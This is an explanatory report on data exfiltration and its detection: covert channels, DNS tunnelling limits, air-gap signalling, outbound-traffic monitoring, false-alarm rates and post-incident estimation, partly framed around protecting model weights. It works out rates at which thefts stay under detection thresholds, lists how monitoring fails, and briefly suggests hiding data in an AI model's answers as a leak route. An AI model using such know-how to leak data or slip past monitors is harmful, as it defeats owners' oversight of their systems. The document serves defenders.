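A limit on outbound transfers affects only the connections that the company measures. An intruder who can't use those connections may try a covert channel, which carries data over a path not intended for communication, or not intended for that data. Most covert channels would take centuries to carry a terabyte, but many can carry a password in minutes.

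### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term "covert channel" while discussing a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A program that leaks data generally leaves no sign, unlike one that does its job badly, which produces wrong answers.

The program might save the data in a file that its owner can read later, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson used "covert channel" only for cases like the last one, where the path isn't meant to carry information. Later writers use the term more broadly and distinguish two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something the computer stores, and another reads the change.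 In a timing channel, one program affects how long an operation takes, and another measures the delay.

In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US government's National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) keeps the distinction between storage and timing channels but notes that it isn't fundamental in theory. The distinction matters to defenders because a computer can usually log changes to stored items, while some timing channels are impractical to log.

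Lampson's simplest solution, which he considered impractical, was to forbid the confined program from calling any other program. He also proposed letting the customer decide everything that goes into a channel, such as the amount on the bill, with the operating system enforcing those decisions. Because enforcement could take substantial resources, he suggested limiting how much a channel can carry instead, if the customer can accept some leakage.

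### Capacity and noise

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry data without errors. Without noise, the formula is:

capacity in bits per second = bits per symbol × symbols per second

A symbol is one signal, such as a short or long delay. Choosing between two symbols conveys one bit, and choosing among four conveys two bits. A program that can produce either a short or a long delay ten times a second therefore has a capacity of 10 bit/s.

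Other programs also slow the computer down, so the receiver sometimes mistakes a short delay for a long one. If the receiver misreads a fraction p of the symbols at random, each symbol conveys only:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

With 11% of symbols misread, the capacity halves to 5 bit/s, because the sender has to add redundant symbols so that the receiver can correct the errors. With 50% misread, the receiver can do no better than guess, and the capacity is zero. With 49% misread, about 250 bits a day still get through, almost enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Lampson made the same point without the formula: information can get through reliably however small the program's effect on the computer, as long as it isn't zero.

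Gligor calculates the capacity of two storage channels in the Secure Xenix operating system from the measured speed of its operations on an IBM desktop computer. One could carry 47.6 bit/s and the other about 0.5 bit/s. These laboratory figures assume that no other programs are running, so they are maximums for that machine. A modern computer performs the same operations much faster, which would raise the capacity.

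### The 1985 thresholds

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers include a chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, that sets capacity thresholds by policy rather than measurement. It classes a capacity above 100 bit/s as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit/s in most settings and recommends that a system be able to log the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bit/s.

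Gligor argues that the right limit on a channel's speed depends on what the computer holds. A channel of 0.1 bit/s can leak a 64-bit encryption key in less than 11 minutes, so it is too fast for a system whose keys stay in use for eight hours. But Gligor would tolerate 10,000 bit/s on a system that holds 10,000 satellite images, because leaking less than 0.2% of them would take an hour and would very probably show up in the logs.

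The second example depends heavily on someone reading those logs. The images total about 2.6 GB. A 10,000 bit/s channel could leak all of them in 24 days, and the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 16 times as long.

### Data in DNS lookups

Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numerical address that matches a website's name. If no nearby DNS server has the address stored, the lookup goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner can see the name in the lookup, so an intruder who owns a domain can receive small amounts of data this way. Companies can't simply block DNS, because most internet connections depend on it. According to ICANN's *What Is a DNS Covert Channel*, few organisations examine this traffic for threats.

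*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to limit how much data can leave in DNS lookups without detection. The method records each computer's lookups to each registered domain and compresses the record without losing any information, so the compressed size can't be smaller than the amount of hidden data. It compresses the names, types of lookup and timing separately, then adds up the sizes. If the total for one computer and one domain exceeds 4 kB (4,096 bytes) in a day, an analyst investigates.

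The method is meant to overestimate leaks slightly, and in tests with files of known size its estimates were 5% to 11% too high. It also raises far fewer false alarms than simply adding up the length of all the names, which produced 200 times as many alerts because antivirus programs, backup services and others legitimately send long, random-looking names.

The researchers chose a 4 kB threshold to suit the analysts' workload. On networks where they could see individual computers, it led to one or two investigations a week once analysts had dealt with the familiar domains. Lowering it to 256 bytes would have increased the number of domains to check about 50-fold at one site.

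Paxson and colleagues also applied the method to 230 billion lookups from real networks, using a higher threshold where the records combined lookups from many computers. They confirmed 59 DNS tunnels, which are connections that carry other traffic inside lookups and replies. Of these, 52 belonged to products for evading censorship or getting free Wi-Fi, and staff at a research laboratory had set up two more to avoid paying for Wi-Fi. The researchers couldn't explain the other five. They also found lookups by malware, but none of the confirmed tunnels was known to carry stolen company data.

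The limit of 4 kB a day applies to each pair of computer and domain, so an intruder with 100 computers and ten domains could send about 4.1 MB a day below the threshold, enough to move 1 GB in eight months. The researchers suggest also adding up what each computer sends to all domains, except the major legitimate services. Adding up the whole network's lookups to each domain would help against an intruder who uses many computers.

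DNS can also carry far more than the threshold if nobody is monitoring it. In tests, DNS tunnels have reached 110 kB a second, or 0.88 Mbit/s. If an intruder could send data out at that rate, 1 TB would take 105 days. But the name in a lookup can be at most 255 bytes, so the transfer would need at least 37 million lookups a day. At a national research laboratory that Paxson and colleagues studied, about 6,800 computers made 28 million a day in total, so a single computer making 37 million would be very easy to spot.

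Slow leaks are harder to detect. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) describes a detector that checks the past six hours of lookups to each domain every hour. It compares features such as the length, randomness and variety of the names with those of normal traffic. Once it flags a domain, it blocks all further lookups to that domain.

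The researchers tested the detector on a week of real DNS traffic from the internet company Akamai, averaging 35 million lookups an hour, to which they added simulated traffic from two tunnelling tools and two malware programs. It detected all four, though four cases are too few to establish a detection rate. Two earlier methods detected only the tunnelling tools. The detector wrongly flagged 18 domains in six days, 12 of them belonging to security services, which a company could exempt. It ignores any domain that receives lookups for fewer than ten different names in six hours, so a thief could send about 10 kB a day, or 0.9 bit/s, through such a domain undetected.

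One of the simulations copied malware that, according to Nadler and colleagues, sent 56 million payment card numbers from the retailer Home Depot through DNS over six months in 2014. They didn't have the original traffic, so they estimated its rate by spreading the cards evenly over the six months. If each number took 16 bytes, the total was about 0.9 GB, sent at an average of 450 bit/s. DNS suited this theft because each card number was useful on its own and small enough to fit in a single lookup.

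### Across an air gap

Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers physically separate from outside networks, which is known as an air gap. Researchers have shown that malware on such a computer can still signal to a nearby receiver through light, sound, heat or radio emissions. *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists rates from one bit an hour for heat, over 40 cm, to 4,800 bit/s for electromagnetic emissions. Its own channel, which uses the hard drive's indicator light, reached 4,000 bit/s. The rates in *xLED* (2017) are similar.

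All of these results are experimental. The 2017 rates are not an upper limit, because a more recent experiment, *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), describes a radio channel with a longer range and higher rates than earlier ones. Another, *SPECTER* (2026), uses control of USB power.

An attack outside the laboratory would be harder. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the malware is already on the isolated computer and that nothing interferes with the signal. The receiver also has to be within range. The survey describes the stolen data as small items such as passwords and authentication keys.

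In published cases of real attacks, spies used USB drives instead. SecurityWeek reported in 2021 that the security company ESET had examined 17 sets of espionage tools built for air-gapped networks, spanning 15 years, and found that all of them used USB drives. The drives carried data in and out, according to SecurityBrief UK. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later group, GoldenJackal, which also used USB drives and stole from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

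ESET could study only discovered tools, and sending data by flickering an indicator light leaves no drive for investigators to examine. Still, a spy who can get a USB drive in and out has little reason to use anything slower. Carrying out a 1 TB drive once a week averages 13 Mbit/s, more than six times the rate of APT1's largest known theft. For bulk data, checking and logging every drive that crosses the air gap is therefore more urgent than covering indicator lights.

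### Transfer times

The table applies the earlier formula, 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second, to these rates.

| Channel or limit | Where the rate comes from | Rate | 10 kB of keys | 1 GB of code | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, fastest listed | Laboratory | 8 bits an hour | 14 months | 114,000 years | 114 million years |
| Logging threshold, 1985 | Policy | 0.1 bit/s | 9 days | 2,500 years | 2.5 million years |
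| DNS threshold of Paxson and colleagues | Policy, tested on real networks | 0.38 bit/s | 2.4 days | 670 years | 670,000 years |
| DNS leak that the detector of Nadler and colleagues ignores | Calculated from its settings | 0.9 bit/s | 1 day | 270 years | 270,000 years |
| "Acceptable" limit, 1985 | Policy | 1 bit/s | 22 hours | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| "High" threshold, 1985 | Policy | 100 bit/s | 13 minutes | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |
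| Home Depot card theft | Estimated from a real intrusion | 450 bit/s | 3 minutes | 7 months | 560 years |
| Hard-drive light | Laboratory | 4,000 bit/s | 20 seconds | 23 days | 63 years |
| Electromagnetic, fastest listed in 2017 | Laboratory | 4,800 bit/s | 17 seconds | 19 days | 53 years |
| Fast DNS tunnel, if it could send at this rate | Test | 880,000 bit/s | 0.1 seconds | 2.5 hours | 105 days |

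Nearly all of these channels can leak keys, passwords and short documents. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes and takes 43 minutes to send even at 0.1 bit/s. It can be worth as much as the data it protects, because a thief who has already copied a terabyte of encrypted weights, perhaps from a backup, may need only the key to read them.

An intruder with weeks or months could move a code archive over the faster channels, but could not move a terabyte without a channel of unusual capacity or many channels at once. The capacities of parallel channels roughly add up, so moving 1 TB in 30 days would take about 31,000 channels of 100 bit/s, or 640 of 4,800 bit/s. A large data centre has enough machines for that, but the intruder would have to control hundreds or thousands of them, and the receiver would have to tell their signals apart. An AI model's answers are a more plausible route, because a busy service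 sends so much text that even a little hidden data in each answer adds up.

### Reducing capacity

Removing a covert channel can mean giving up something the computer needs, such as the sharing of a processor between programs. Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that closing the covert channels Lampson described would slow computers unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Defenders therefore often leave the channel in place and reduce its capacity.

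One way to reduce a covert channel's capacity is to add noise. An operating system can make its clock slightly unpredictable so that programs can't measure short delays accurately. Gligor reports that this "fuzzy time" slowed one type of computer by only 5% to 6%. Running extra programs that interfere with the signal can cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%, but it takes processing time from legitimate work. A 75% cut makes a transfer take four times as long, so stealing keys would take 53 minutes instead of 13. Protecting a key therefore requires much stronger noise.

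Delays can be less disruptive if they apply only to unusual events. Some storage channels work by repeatedly filling up a shared resource, which makes other programs' requests fail. Adding a delay to each failed request greatly slows such a channel but rarely affects ordinary programs, because their requests seldom fail.

A company can make all its computers use its own DNS server, which answers repeated lookups from memory, so fewer lookups leave the network. It can also limit how many new names each computer may look up. A server that holds model weights may need only a handful of outside domains, so the company can block that server's lookups for all others, which keeps them from reaching an intruder's own domain. Office computers need far more domains, so a list of permitted ones would require constant exceptions.

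Distance is the simplest defence across an air gap. Keeping phones and other unapproved devices out of the room stops a channel that reaches only 40 cm, and covering a window blocks light from an indicator lamp. Neither measure is enough against *TEMPEST-LoRa*, whose signals can pass through thick concrete walls, so the most sensitive sites may also need electromagnetic shielding.

Some capacity usually remains, so it also helps to replace keys before they can leak in full. At 0.002 bit/s, the limit Gligor suggests for short-lived keys, a 256-bit key takes almost 36 hours to leak. A company that replaces the key every day would do so before all of it leaked, provided each new key is independent of the last. But replacing a key doesn't protect data that a thief has already copied and that was encrypted with the old key.

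## Monitoring outbound traffic: methods, error rates and blind spots

Covert channels are so slow that terabytes usually leave over ordinary connections, which a company can record. A defender with no monitoring in place would probably start with flow records, which are cheap, and later add content inspection, because it costs more and intrudes more on employees.

### Flow records and per-machine baselines

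Most routers and firewalls can export flow records, so using these records mainly requires storage and someone's time to look at the results. Flow records never include content, so encryption doesn't make them less informative, but an analyst can't tell from them whether 10 GB of outbound data was a backup or a design archive.

*Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2016) tested such baselines on a real network of about 10,000 machines, which produced about 140 million flow records a day. Each day's records took up 1.7 GB, so a year's worth would fit on a 1 TB disk. The daily analysis took less than two minutes on one server.

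For each machine, the system counted the megabytes sent out, the connections opened and the outside addresses contacted. It compared these counts with the machine's median over the previous 14 days and with all the other machines' counts that day. It also scored how unusual the combination of changes was, so a machine that suddenly sent much more data to fewer addresses, for example, would score highly. Analysts received a ranked list of machines and could check as many as they had time for.

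The researchers then added simulated thefts to the records. They chose the machine in the middle of one day's upload ranking, which had sent about 4 MB, and added 40 GB, roughly the size of a database stolen from the dating site Ashley Madison. This moved the machine to first in the ranking. Adding 9 GB instead, the size of a password theft from Adobe, moved it to second. Sorting the machines by bytes sent would have put it third with 40 GB added and seventh with 9 GB.

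They repeated the test over 140 days, adding smaller and larger thefts to both quiet and busy machines. The table gives the median rank for some of these combinations, where a rank of 1 is the most suspicious.

| Data added in a day | Quiet machine (25th percentile) | Median machine | Busy machine (95th percentile) | Median machine, sorted by bytes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | 25 | 64 | 149 | 159 |
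| 500 MB | 6 | 17 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| 1 GB | 3 | 9.5 | 31 | 34 |
| 10 GB | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A team that checks 50 machines a day would probably find a theft as fast as APT1's largest, about 21 GB a day, if all the data left from one machine. It would probably miss a theft as slow as the C-17 one, about 90 MB a day, unless the data left from a machine that normally sends little.

The table doesn't support Marchetti and colleagues' conclusion that their system would always detect a theft of 500 MB a day. A median rank of 48.5 means that on nearly half the days, the busy machine would have fallen outside the top 50. For thefts of 200 MB or less from such a machine, sorting by bytes alone did better than their system. The system also counted only connections that inside machines opened, so it would miss an intruder who logs in from outside and downloads files.

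A daily ranking is too slow for a burst that finishes within hours. Colajanni, Guido and Marchetti later proposed a system that monitors each machine continuously.

### New destinations

The same flow records show when traffic goes to a new destination, even if the traffic is encrypted, and a list of past destinations is easy to keep. The difficulty is the number of rare addresses. On a single day, machines in the network that Marchetti and colleagues studied contacted about two million outside addresses exactly once, or 200 for every machine. Many of these addresses belonged to cloud providers.

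Exempting cloud providers would remove many of these false alarms, but the company would then miss uploads like Chimera's. Cisco Talos' *Everyday tools extraordinary crimes* describes thefts in which even the programs that sent the files were legitimate. Destination checks therefore work best on servers that contact few outside addresses. On office computers, they are more useful for ranking machines that already send unusual volumes of data.

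### Adding up small excesses

A theft can stay under a daily threshold for months. A cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up each day's excess over normal traffic instead of judging each day separately. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and by 2009 it was the most widespread method for detecting changes in network traffic, according to *Detection and localization of change-points in high-dimensional network traffic data* (2009). Farkas (2016), in *CUSUM Anomaly Detection*, says its strength is detecting small shifts in an average.

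The rule for each day is:

new total = old total + today's traffic − normal traffic − allowance

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit.

Suppose a machine normally sends 10 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 2 GB. The allowance is 1 GB and the limit is 10 GB. On day 4, an intruder begins sending about 3.3 GB a day, enough to move a terabyte in 300 days.

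| Day | Sent (GB) | Sent minus 11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | +4 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | +1 | 9 |
| 8 | 14 | +3 | 12, alarm |

A fixed alarm at 16 GB, three standard deviations above normal, would not have gone off at any point in the theft. The CUSUM raises an alarm on the fifth day, when the intruder has taken about 1.7% of the terabyte. Smaller excesses take longer to detect. If the traffic follows a bell curve and the days are independent, a standard approximation puts detection at about 140 days for an intruder who adds only 0.5 GB a day. By then the intruder has taken about 70 GB, but taking the full terabyte at that rate would require more than five years.

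The same approximation gives one false alarm per machine every 940 days, or about 11 a day across 10,000 machines. Real traffic would probably produce more, because it has far more extreme days than a bell curve does.

Traffic also follows daily and weekly cycles, which Jeske (2019), in *CUSUM Techniques for Timeslot Sequences With Applications to Network Surveillance*, treats as one of the main difficulties. A detector that compares a busy Monday with a weekly average adds up normal Monday traffic as if it were excess. Münz and Carle, in *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, first forecast the traffic and then applied CUSUM to the forecast errors. This detected anomalies well in real data from an internet provider once they had chosen suitable settings. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays is simpler but requires several months of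 records.

CUSUM uses only byte counts, so encryption doesn't affect it. It takes almost no computation, but the company has to choose an allowance and a limit for each kind of machine.

### Matching content

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing files and messages for signs of confidential material, such as a project's code name, text in the format of a part number, or fingerprints computed from known confidential files. It can recognise a single stolen drawing that is too small to stand out by size.

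*Data Exfiltration via Web/Cloud*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, scores log sources by how useful they are for detecting such thefts. Data loss prevention (DLP) alerts scored highest, at 28.7. Flow records and firewall logs scored much lower because they show that data left but not which data. These scores aren't detection rates, and they probably overstate DLP's usefulness against the kind of theft APT1 carried out, because DLP at the network edge can't read password-protected archives, while a byte count can still reveal the transfer. DLP software on the employee's computer has a better chance because it may read the files before the intruder packs them.

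Keeping the descriptions up to date takes the most work, because engineers create new files every day and someone has to decide which are confidential. Staff also have to check matches that turn out to be innocent, such as when an engineer sends a drawing to a supplier who is entitled to it.

### TLS inspection

Most web traffic is encrypted, so data loss prevention (DLP) software at the network edge needs TLS inspection to read it. A gateway decrypts each connection for inspection, then encrypts it again before sending it on. Even when the gateway can't open an archive, it can detect one being sent to an unfamiliar account, which may be reason enough to investigate.

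Employees' computers accept this inspection because the company has configured them to trust certificates that the gateway issues. Schneier (2019), in *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection*, quotes the US National Security Agency's view that the primary risk is misuse of this ability to issue trusted certificates. An intruder who takes over the gateway gains the same ability. According to *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a gateway that fails to check websites' certificates properly can also weaken security for every system behind it.

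The gateway also needs enough processing power to decrypt everything. Companies often exempt banking and medical sites for privacy, and some programs will not connect through a gateway. Nobody examines the content of exempted connections.

Many companies have inspected traffic to their own servers without a gateway, by recording the connections and decrypting the copies with the servers' keys. Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* that TLS 1.3, the newest version, interferes with this because it protects past connections even if someone later obtains the server's key. In *Now Available*, NIST, the American standards agency, announces its final guide to the alternatives, which covers servers in a company's own data centres. These methods could help when an intruder leaves an archive on the company's web server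 and downloads it from outside, but not when the intruder uploads it to Dropbox.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations report high detection rates, but mostly on traffic that researchers generated. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested detectors on DNS lookups hidden inside encrypted web traffic. The test transfers carried an image file in six ways and produced 301 flows. Two of the machine-learning models detected 299 of them, while a third, simpler model detected 18. Three of the six scenarios had only one flow each, so a 100% detection rate in those means that one flow was detected.

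*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) describes a detector for data theft through I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The first stage separates I2P traffic from everything else. It found 99.7% of I2P traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 0.006%. The second stage separates theft from web browsing within I2P. The test used file transfers and peer-to-peer traffic in place of real thefts. The second stage detected 92.85% of these substitutes but wrongly flagged 12.57% of browsing sessions.

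*Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025) tests a monitor that runs beneath a computer's operating system. Adding network data to disk and memory data raised the monitor's score for telling theft programs from harmless ones by 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The laboratory test did not include several programs running at once, which is how people normally use a computer.

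A detector that works in the laboratory may do much worse on a company's network. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites large drops in performance when intrusion detectors are used on another network's traffic. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) concludes from one experiment that the classifiers tested could not work reliably on a network absent from their training data. Both results concern intrusion detection in general, but outbound traffic differs between companies at least as much.

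The security company Picus runs simulated attacks on its customers' real networks. It ran more than 338 million between January and June 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*). The customers' systems logged 58% of them but raised an alert for only 14%. Defences did especially badly against exfiltration in 2025, when they blocked just 3% of simulated thefts, down from 9% in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*). Picus benefits from alarming results because it sells these simulations, and its customers may not be typical. Even so, these low figures come from real networks, so they are more relevant to an ordinary company than a laboratory result of 99%.

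### Ten false alarms a day

If a company has 10,000 machines and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them each day, it will get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, compared with perhaps one real theft in several years.

The share of alerts that are real depends on three numbers:

share real = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the chance that the detector flags a machine on a day when data is being stolen from it, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of all machine-days that involve theft. If one machine in a network of 10,000 leaks data for 30 days in three years, b is 30 ÷ (10,000 × 1,095), or about 0.0003%. With d at 90% and f at 0.1%, analysts would see 27 real alerts and about 10,950 false ones over that period, so about one alert in 400 would be real.

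Raising d from 90% to 99% would add fewer than three real alerts, while cutting f to 0.01% would remove more than 9,800 false ones. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, ten alerts a day take more than three hours. Checking the top 50 machines in the ranking system at the same pace would take almost 17 hours, a full day's work for at least two people.

A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. The I2P detector's first stage wrongly flags about 60 in every million normal flows, and its designers expected this to produce six to eight alerts an hour. The network that Marchetti and colleagues studied carried 140 million flows a day, and at that volume the same rate would produce about 350 alerts an hour.

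Tests usually make alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice, because the test data contains so many attacks. In the I2P test, 67.8% of the traffic in the second stage counted as theft, so about 94% of that stage's alerts were correct. If only one I2P session in 1,000 were a theft, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be correct. *Flag the flow* evaluated eight classifiers for theft through DNS on more than a million records, about a quarter of them malicious, which is a far higher share than in any company's DNS traffic.

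Watching fewer machines greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If 20 servers hold the most valuable designs, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per server per day gives one false alarm every 50 days, so the company has time to investigate each one thoroughly. Requiring two signs at once, such as a large upload and a new archive, also cuts false alarms, though by less than multiplying the two rates suggests, because a harmless event such as a planned move to a new storage system would set off both.

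### How monitoring fails

A working detector can still miss a theft because of how the company runs it. Most of these failures leave signs that someone can check for.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Route without sensors | The internet provider counts more outgoing bytes than the flow records do |
| Expired certificate | The number of decrypted connections collapses while total traffic stays level |
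| Short log retention | A search for an older date returns nothing |
| Baseline learned during a theft | The machine matches its own past but sends far more than similar machines |
| Alerts nobody reads | Alerts stay unopened, or analysts close them within seconds |

The comparison with the internet provider's count doesn't cover data that leaves directly from a cloud service. In the SolarWinds intrusions, Russian hackers took data through the interfaces that programs use to reach cloud services, and the usual web console logs didn't record the activity (NSA's *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024)). A company can look for such gaps by taking a harmless action through each interface and checking whether it appears in the log.

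Some inspection devices block encrypted traffic when a certificate expires, and employees complain within minutes. Others let the traffic through unexamined, as happened at the credit-reporting company Equifax, and nobody may notice. A daily count of decrypted connections would reveal the change by the next morning.

A baseline fails if the traffic it is built from already includes the theft. Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload (Generic)* (2026) describes a commercial alert with a 30-day baseline, much shorter than a typical espionage intrusion. A 14-day median adapts even faster. After eight days of steady theft, most days in the window include it, so the machine no longer stands out from its own past. Comparing the machine with similar ones still works, as does using an older baseline that the company has kept.

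Alerts go unread partly because so many are false alarms. Palo Alto Networks rates its large-upload alert as low severity, so a busy team will probably look at it late, if at all. Analysts can also silence a noisy rule by excluding a machine or program from it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate in detection rules and persist. An expiry date is a simple safeguard, because an exclusion that was sensible when added may not remain so.

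Some alerts never reach an analyst. Underhill reports that, in the 2026 Picus data, performance problems accounted for 49% of detection rule failures and log collection problems for 41%.

### Measuring detection with dummy data

A company can test what its monitoring detects by simulating a theft. The person responsible for the network authorises the test in writing, and a small team then creates dummy files and sends them to an outside server that the company controls. The analysts shouldn't know the date, or they will pay more attention than usual. At least one manager has to know about the test, so that nobody calls the police or shuts down a production system.

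The team starts with a small transfer and sends larger ones on later days, for example 100 MB, 1 GB and then 10 GB. The detection threshold is the smallest size that reliably raises an alert. It will differ between machines, as the ranking study found, so the test should include a busy server and a quiet desktop, each route out of the network, and at least one weekend. Testing DLP software requires dummy files with the same markings or patterns as real confidential ones, because random data tests only the volume alarms.

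To measure response time, the team records when the transfer started, when the alert appeared, when someone opened it and when someone cut the connection. Suppose the alert appeared 5 minutes after the transfer started, and someone opened it at 35 minutes and cut the connection at 40. A thief using a gigabit line would have taken 300 GB by then. A faster detector could save at most 5 of those minutes, while opening the alert sooner could save up to 30.

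A few successful tests don't establish a high detection rate. If the monitoring detects all ten test transfers, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, since a detector with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time. The team should also keep test days out of the baselines, or the detectors will treat such transfers as normal.

Tests that include legitimate transfers can also measure false alarms. MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators* describes a study in which more than 150 employees moved material off a live corporate network. Some played an insider sending it to a competitor, while others sent material to a customer for legitimate reasons. The researchers recorded sensor data for weeks before and after, and are still working out which signs distinguish the two groups. Some of the techniques the mock insiders used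 were also routine among the rest of the workforce.

A company can go further and hire a red team, a group of authorised hackers who attempt a full intrusion. In August, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported on two such exercises by CISA, the American agency. One organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other noticed nothing, even though the red team had gained control of its central login system.

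## Establishing how much data was taken

When monitoring misses a theft, investigators must estimate its size from the records that remain. The estimate is usually a range, from the amount of data that certainly left the network to the most that could have left.

Investigators' first job is to stop the automatic deletion of logs. A company that keeps logs for 90 days loses the oldest day of evidence every day until someone turns deletion off.

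Investigators then work out when the intruder had access. The end of that period is usually clear, because someone closed the intruder's last account or removed the last backdoor. The start is harder to find. The earliest surviving login or malware file shows only that the intruder was in by that date, and intruders sometimes change the timestamps on files. Old backups can help when the logs don't go back far enough. If a backdoor is in the March backup but not in the February one, it was installed between the two.

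### What each record can establish

| Record | What it gives | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent to the intruder's known addresses | Lower bound | Some of the traffic was commands or innocent |
| All bytes sent out by machines the intruder controlled | Upper bound for the days recorded | Data left by a route without sensors |
| Archive found on a machine, or traces of a deleted one | Neither, until a transfer matches it | The intruder never sent it |
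| Log of files that the intruder's accounts read | Upper bound | Auditing was off, or the intruder copied a backup instead |
| Cloud log of downloads | Lower bound | Downloads failed partway, or the employee made them |
| Access rights of the intruder's accounts | Upper bound | The intruder had another account |
| Files on a seized server, or published by the thief | Lower bound | The files are fake or come from another theft |
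| Total stated by the thief | Neither | The thief exaggerates |

Bytes are easy to miscount. If a transfer passes through two routers that both export flow records, adding up all the records counts it twice. The logs of a web proxy, a gateway that handles employees' web traffic, usually record the user and the site, but investigators have to add up the bytes sent, not those received. Many routers record only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000, and multiply to estimate the total. That is accurate enough for a bulk theft. Sending 40 GB takes about 29 million packets, so the sample would contain about 29,000 of them, and the random error would be around 0.6%.

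A deleted archive often leaves its name and size in the disk's records until something overwrites them. If those records show a 12 GB archive, and the flow records show 12.3 GB leaving the same machine 20 minutes later, the intruder almost certainly sent the archive. The extra 0.3 GB is normal transfer overhead. If investigators can recover and open the archive, they also get a list of the files in it.

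After an earlier theft from Berlin's state government, officials used access rights to set an upper bound on what had been taken. According to an official answer published by Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, the theft was limited to the computer of one employee in a senator's office. That computer had no access to personnel files or to data on prisoners and criminal investigations, so officials concluded that the thief hadn't taken any. The conclusion depends on the thief not having reached another computer.

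### A worked example with 90 days of logs

Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on day 300, and a backup confirms the date of entry. The flow records go back 90 days, to day 211. They show four large transfers from one file server to the same outside address, and the server's command log shows that an archive program finished running with encryption on shortly before each transfer.

| Day | Sent |
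|---|---|
| 214 | 12 GB |
| 237 | 9 GB |
| 262 | 11 GB |
| 291 | 8 GB |
| Total | 40 GB |

The archives are gone, so investigators don't know how much compression shrank the files. They try the same two compression ratios as in the 200 GB example, 1.25:1 for mostly documents and 4:1 for mostly code. The accounts the intruder used could read 2 TB of files.

| What happened on the 210 unrecorded days | Archives sent in all | Original files at 1.25:1 | Original files at 4:1 |
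|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left | 40 GB | 50 GB | 160 GB |
| Data left at the same average rate | 133 GB | 167 GB | 533 GB |
| Everything the intruder could read left | 0.5 to 1.6 TB | 2 TB | 2 TB |

The amount taken is therefore between 50 GB and 2 TB. Uncertainty about compression accounts for a factor of 3.2, and the missing days account for a factor of 12.5 to 40.

The lower end of the range assumes that all four transfers were stolen archives and that compression shrank the files by at least a fifth. It also counts repeat copies, so if the intruder took the same folder every time, the distinct files might total only 15 GB, the contents of the largest archive. The upper end assumes the intruder had no other accounts, and it leaves out anything staff deleted from the server before day 300. The middle row is based on a guess about how the intruder behaved. An intruder who copied the whole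 file store in the first week and came back only for new documents would have taken far more than that estimate.

Investigators can narrow the range a little. If the file-access log shows which folders the intruder read, investigators can compress their own copy of those folders with the program the intruder used and measure the ratio. At 2:1, the 40 GB of archives would have held 80 GB of files. The internet provider may also have monthly byte counts for the unrecorded period. These are too coarse to reveal a 12 GB transfer, but they might rule out a theft of many terabytes.

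The most defensible public statement would be that at least 40 GB of encrypted archives left between days 211 and 300, and that the company has no flow records from before day 211. If it had waited another 30 days to stop deleting logs, it would also have lost the records of the first two transfers, and the lower bound would have been 19 GB.

### When the logs are empty

Short retention can hide a theft altogether. If an intruder sent data on n separate days, scattered at random over T days of access, and the company has records for the last r days, then:

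chance that the records contain no transfer = (1 − r/T)^n

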